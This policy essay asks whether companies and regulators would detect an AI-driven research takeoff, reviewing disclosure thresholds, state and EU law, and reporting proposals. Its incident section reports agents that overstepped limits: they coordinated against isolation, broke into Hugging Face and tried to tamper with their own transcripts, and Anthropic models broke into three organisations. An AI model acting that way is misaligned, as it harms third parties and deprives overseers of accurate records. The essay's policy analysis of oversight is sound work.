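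A company that kept its best system completely secret would give up revenue that it may need for chips, and a close competitor could take its customers. The leading companies have also been keen to publicise how much of their work AI does. Selective disclosure is probably the more likely problem. Toner and colleagues explain that companies have little incentive to work hard to collect these figures, that some figures would help competitors, and that a company looking for investors may publish only the ones that suit it.

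Employees might also leak the news. Cotra finds that very plausible, but she doubts that rumours at San Francisco parties could influence decisions in Washington, London or Brussels as much as official, undisputed figures could.

### Whether insiders would notice

Insiders have the best view, but they could still miss a takeoff. Anthropic had not found the doubled pace that METR later saw in newer data. Individual employees see even less. A researcher may know that her own experiments are going faster without knowing whether the company's next model will arrive sooner.

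They may also see less as a takeoff approaches. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can understand and to leave less time for reviewing them. An engineer who supervises a thousand AI agents writing training code may know only that the scores went up, whereas she would know what had changed if she had written the code herself.

An incident in July 2026 shows that a company can be slow to learn what its own AI has done. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Instead, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

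Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Those dates show how long the public waited to find out, but not when Anthropic first knew.

The attack on Hugging Face is limited evidence about whether a company would notice a takeoff. It lasted a few days, and Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An acceleration would last for months and affect figures that managers already watch because they want them to improve. A nine-day delay would also do little harm in a takeoff that lasted a year. But a takeoff would be harder to notice in one respect, because a break-in has a victim who can report it, while nobody outside a company would report that its research had sped up.

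Companies can watch their agents more closely, but this takes more computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

### The levels at which companies say they would act

The leading companies have published levels of AI ability at which they promise to act, roughly the kind of alarm that Grace recommends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 each had two comparable levels.

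| Company | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
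| Anthropic, lower | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Tighter security and a written case about the risk of AI pursuing its own goals |
| Anthropic, upper | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average happen in one | Still tighter security |
| Google DeepMind, lower | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | Tighter security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
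| Google DeepMind, upper | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still tighter security and the same review |

These promises can change. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework too, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version on 1 September.

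On that day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework prescribes the same halt for cybersecurity as for self-improvement. OpenAI had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and it began releasing Astra with stronger safeguards on 3 September. So reaching a Critical level may delay a company by only weeks.

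The self-improvement levels are also hard to measure. Nobody can directly observe whether AI is worth as much as an excellent assistant for every researcher, and the framework's definition of Critical includes no test for a superhuman research scientist. The other criterion for Critical is much clearer. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in just four weeks.

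But that sign would come late. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, progress reaches five times its starting pace only 3.8 months before the model's asymptote. If OpenAI took three months to confirm that the pace was sustained, less than one month would remain. This assumes that the takeoff starts from the 2024 pace. If progress had already doubled before the takeoff started, OpenAI would reach its fivefold level earlier in the takeoff, and about four and a half months would remain after the same check. The real process would not follow the curve to its end, but OpenAI would still spend much of the available time confirming the pace.

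Anthropic's old upper level would have given more warning because it required only a doubled pace. METR found about that pace at Anthropic in November, but it used different measures and a different comparison period, so its finding doesn't show that Anthropic had reached the level.

The companies also judge for themselves whether they have reached a level. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision, which doesn't require any outsider's agreement.

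### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper examined how laws in the United States and the European Union treat AI that companies use internally. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, have nearly identical rules on internal use. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

Under both laws, large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of these models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, they must send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

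Neither law defines "extensively". A company may start using a model in a few experiments, give it more tasks each week and end up relying on it, with no clear day when internal deployment began. Companies also decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. Regulators don't receive the test data behind the summaries and can't check them independently.

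Companies also have to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a takeoff could happen without an incident. If a company's AI did three years of research in one year and nothing went wrong, these rules would not require the company to report it.

Each state has one safeguard the other lacks. California protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they blow the whistle, and requires companies to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York makes large developers register, so regulators at least know which companies to ask, although the register doesn't list the systems those companies use internally.

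In the EU, the AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which Kwon and Casper think can include internal deployment. Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to help them comply with the Act. The code requires signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they have to submit their detailed reports on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a high-level description of its safety procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not apply if the internal use is outside the EU.

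A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and trained models. But the department would first have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying non-compliant systems would apply only to systems released outside the company.

Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore comply with every rule without its regulators knowing that a takeoff had begun.

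### Proposals for telling outsiders

Companies now publish test scores when they release a model. Cotra would like them to publish their best internal scores every three months. She would accept publication only at release if companies guaranteed that their internal systems were not far ahead of their public ones.

Cotra doesn't think test scores would give enough warning, because models soon reach the top of any test. She also wants companies to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, what else they use AI for, and the results of any internal trials of its effect on productivity. They would also disclose the worst misbehaviour, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. She thinks the clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but warns that it would come very late.

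Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Companies would report what limits their progress and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, so that outsiders could judge how likely a takeoff is. They would also report AI's share of research contributions and the growth in software efficiency, to show whether a takeoff had begun. Finally, they would explain how they decide to give AI more internal work and how they supervise it.

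Governments could also require independent evaluators to test a system before a company uses it internally, or to work inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data. An evaluator with similar access at an AI company could see an acceleration as it happened, without relying on the company's quarterly summaries.

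### Secrets, competitors and gaming

Companies have reasons to resist disclosing their progress. Cotra explains that if a company reports unusually fast progress, competitors will try to learn its methods and copy them, while reporting slow progress is embarrassing and may put off investors. The details of how a company uses AI in research are also valuable.

She suggests that companies could send their figures to a third party that publishes only an anonymous industry average, but admits that there may be too few companies to hide their identities. For example, if three companies report that AI leads an average of 40% of their research, and two of them have already published figures of 25%, anyone can work out that the third is at 70%. If one company is far ahead, an average also hides that fact, which is the most important one, because three companies at 40% would produce the same number.

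Companies could instead give the figures to a government in confidence. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug makers already handle commercial secrets. Cotra would prefer this to no reporting, but she thinks an office of ten or fifty people would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly and persuade everyone else. If the figures were public, independent experts could study them. She thinks it would be very powerful if a well-known sceptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked at the data and changed his mind.

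Compulsory reporting could also backfire. Some CSET workshop participants who had worked in government said that AI companies were willing to share information informally. Strict rules might lead company lawyers to restrict what staff can say, and could lock in indicators that soon become outdated. One option Toner and colleagues list is to give governments detailed figures and the public more general ones. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the public version includes some measure of the pace of research. Otherwise outsiders would depend on a small office to recognise a takeoff and announce it.

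It is harder to prevent companies from gaming the rules that trigger stricter oversight. Kwon and Casper warn that if the trigger is a test result, a company could train its models with that test in mind. If the trigger is how much important work AI does, regulators have to rely on the company's own description of that work. A threshold for the total computing power used to run a model internally would be harder to game, but it might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

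Computing power may be a better measure for detecting a takeoff than that objection suggests, because it limits how many AI researchers a company can run. But regulators would have to adjust it for software efficiency. If software became ten times as efficient, a company could run ten times as many AI researchers with the same computing power.

### What companies have adopted

Companies have voluntarily adopted some of these ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how they use AI in research, and METR's investigation at Anthropic was an early version of outside evaluation, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Neither company has to keep publishing the same figures, so either could stop when the figures became most informative.

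In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. But the companies had not agreed on basic standards for such evaluations, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), an article from the Greek technology site InfoCom. Even with full access, evaluators would do little to prevent surprise outside the company if they could not publish their findings.

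The same article describes OpenAI's proposal for international technical standards, which would include shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI and common procedures for reporting incidents. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, and OpenAI doesn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Without shared measures, outsiders have no good way to tell when that changes.

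OpenAI has since suggested one such measure and published its own results on it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base limits on AI ability partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If those techniques drove a takeoff, the published trend could still look normal.
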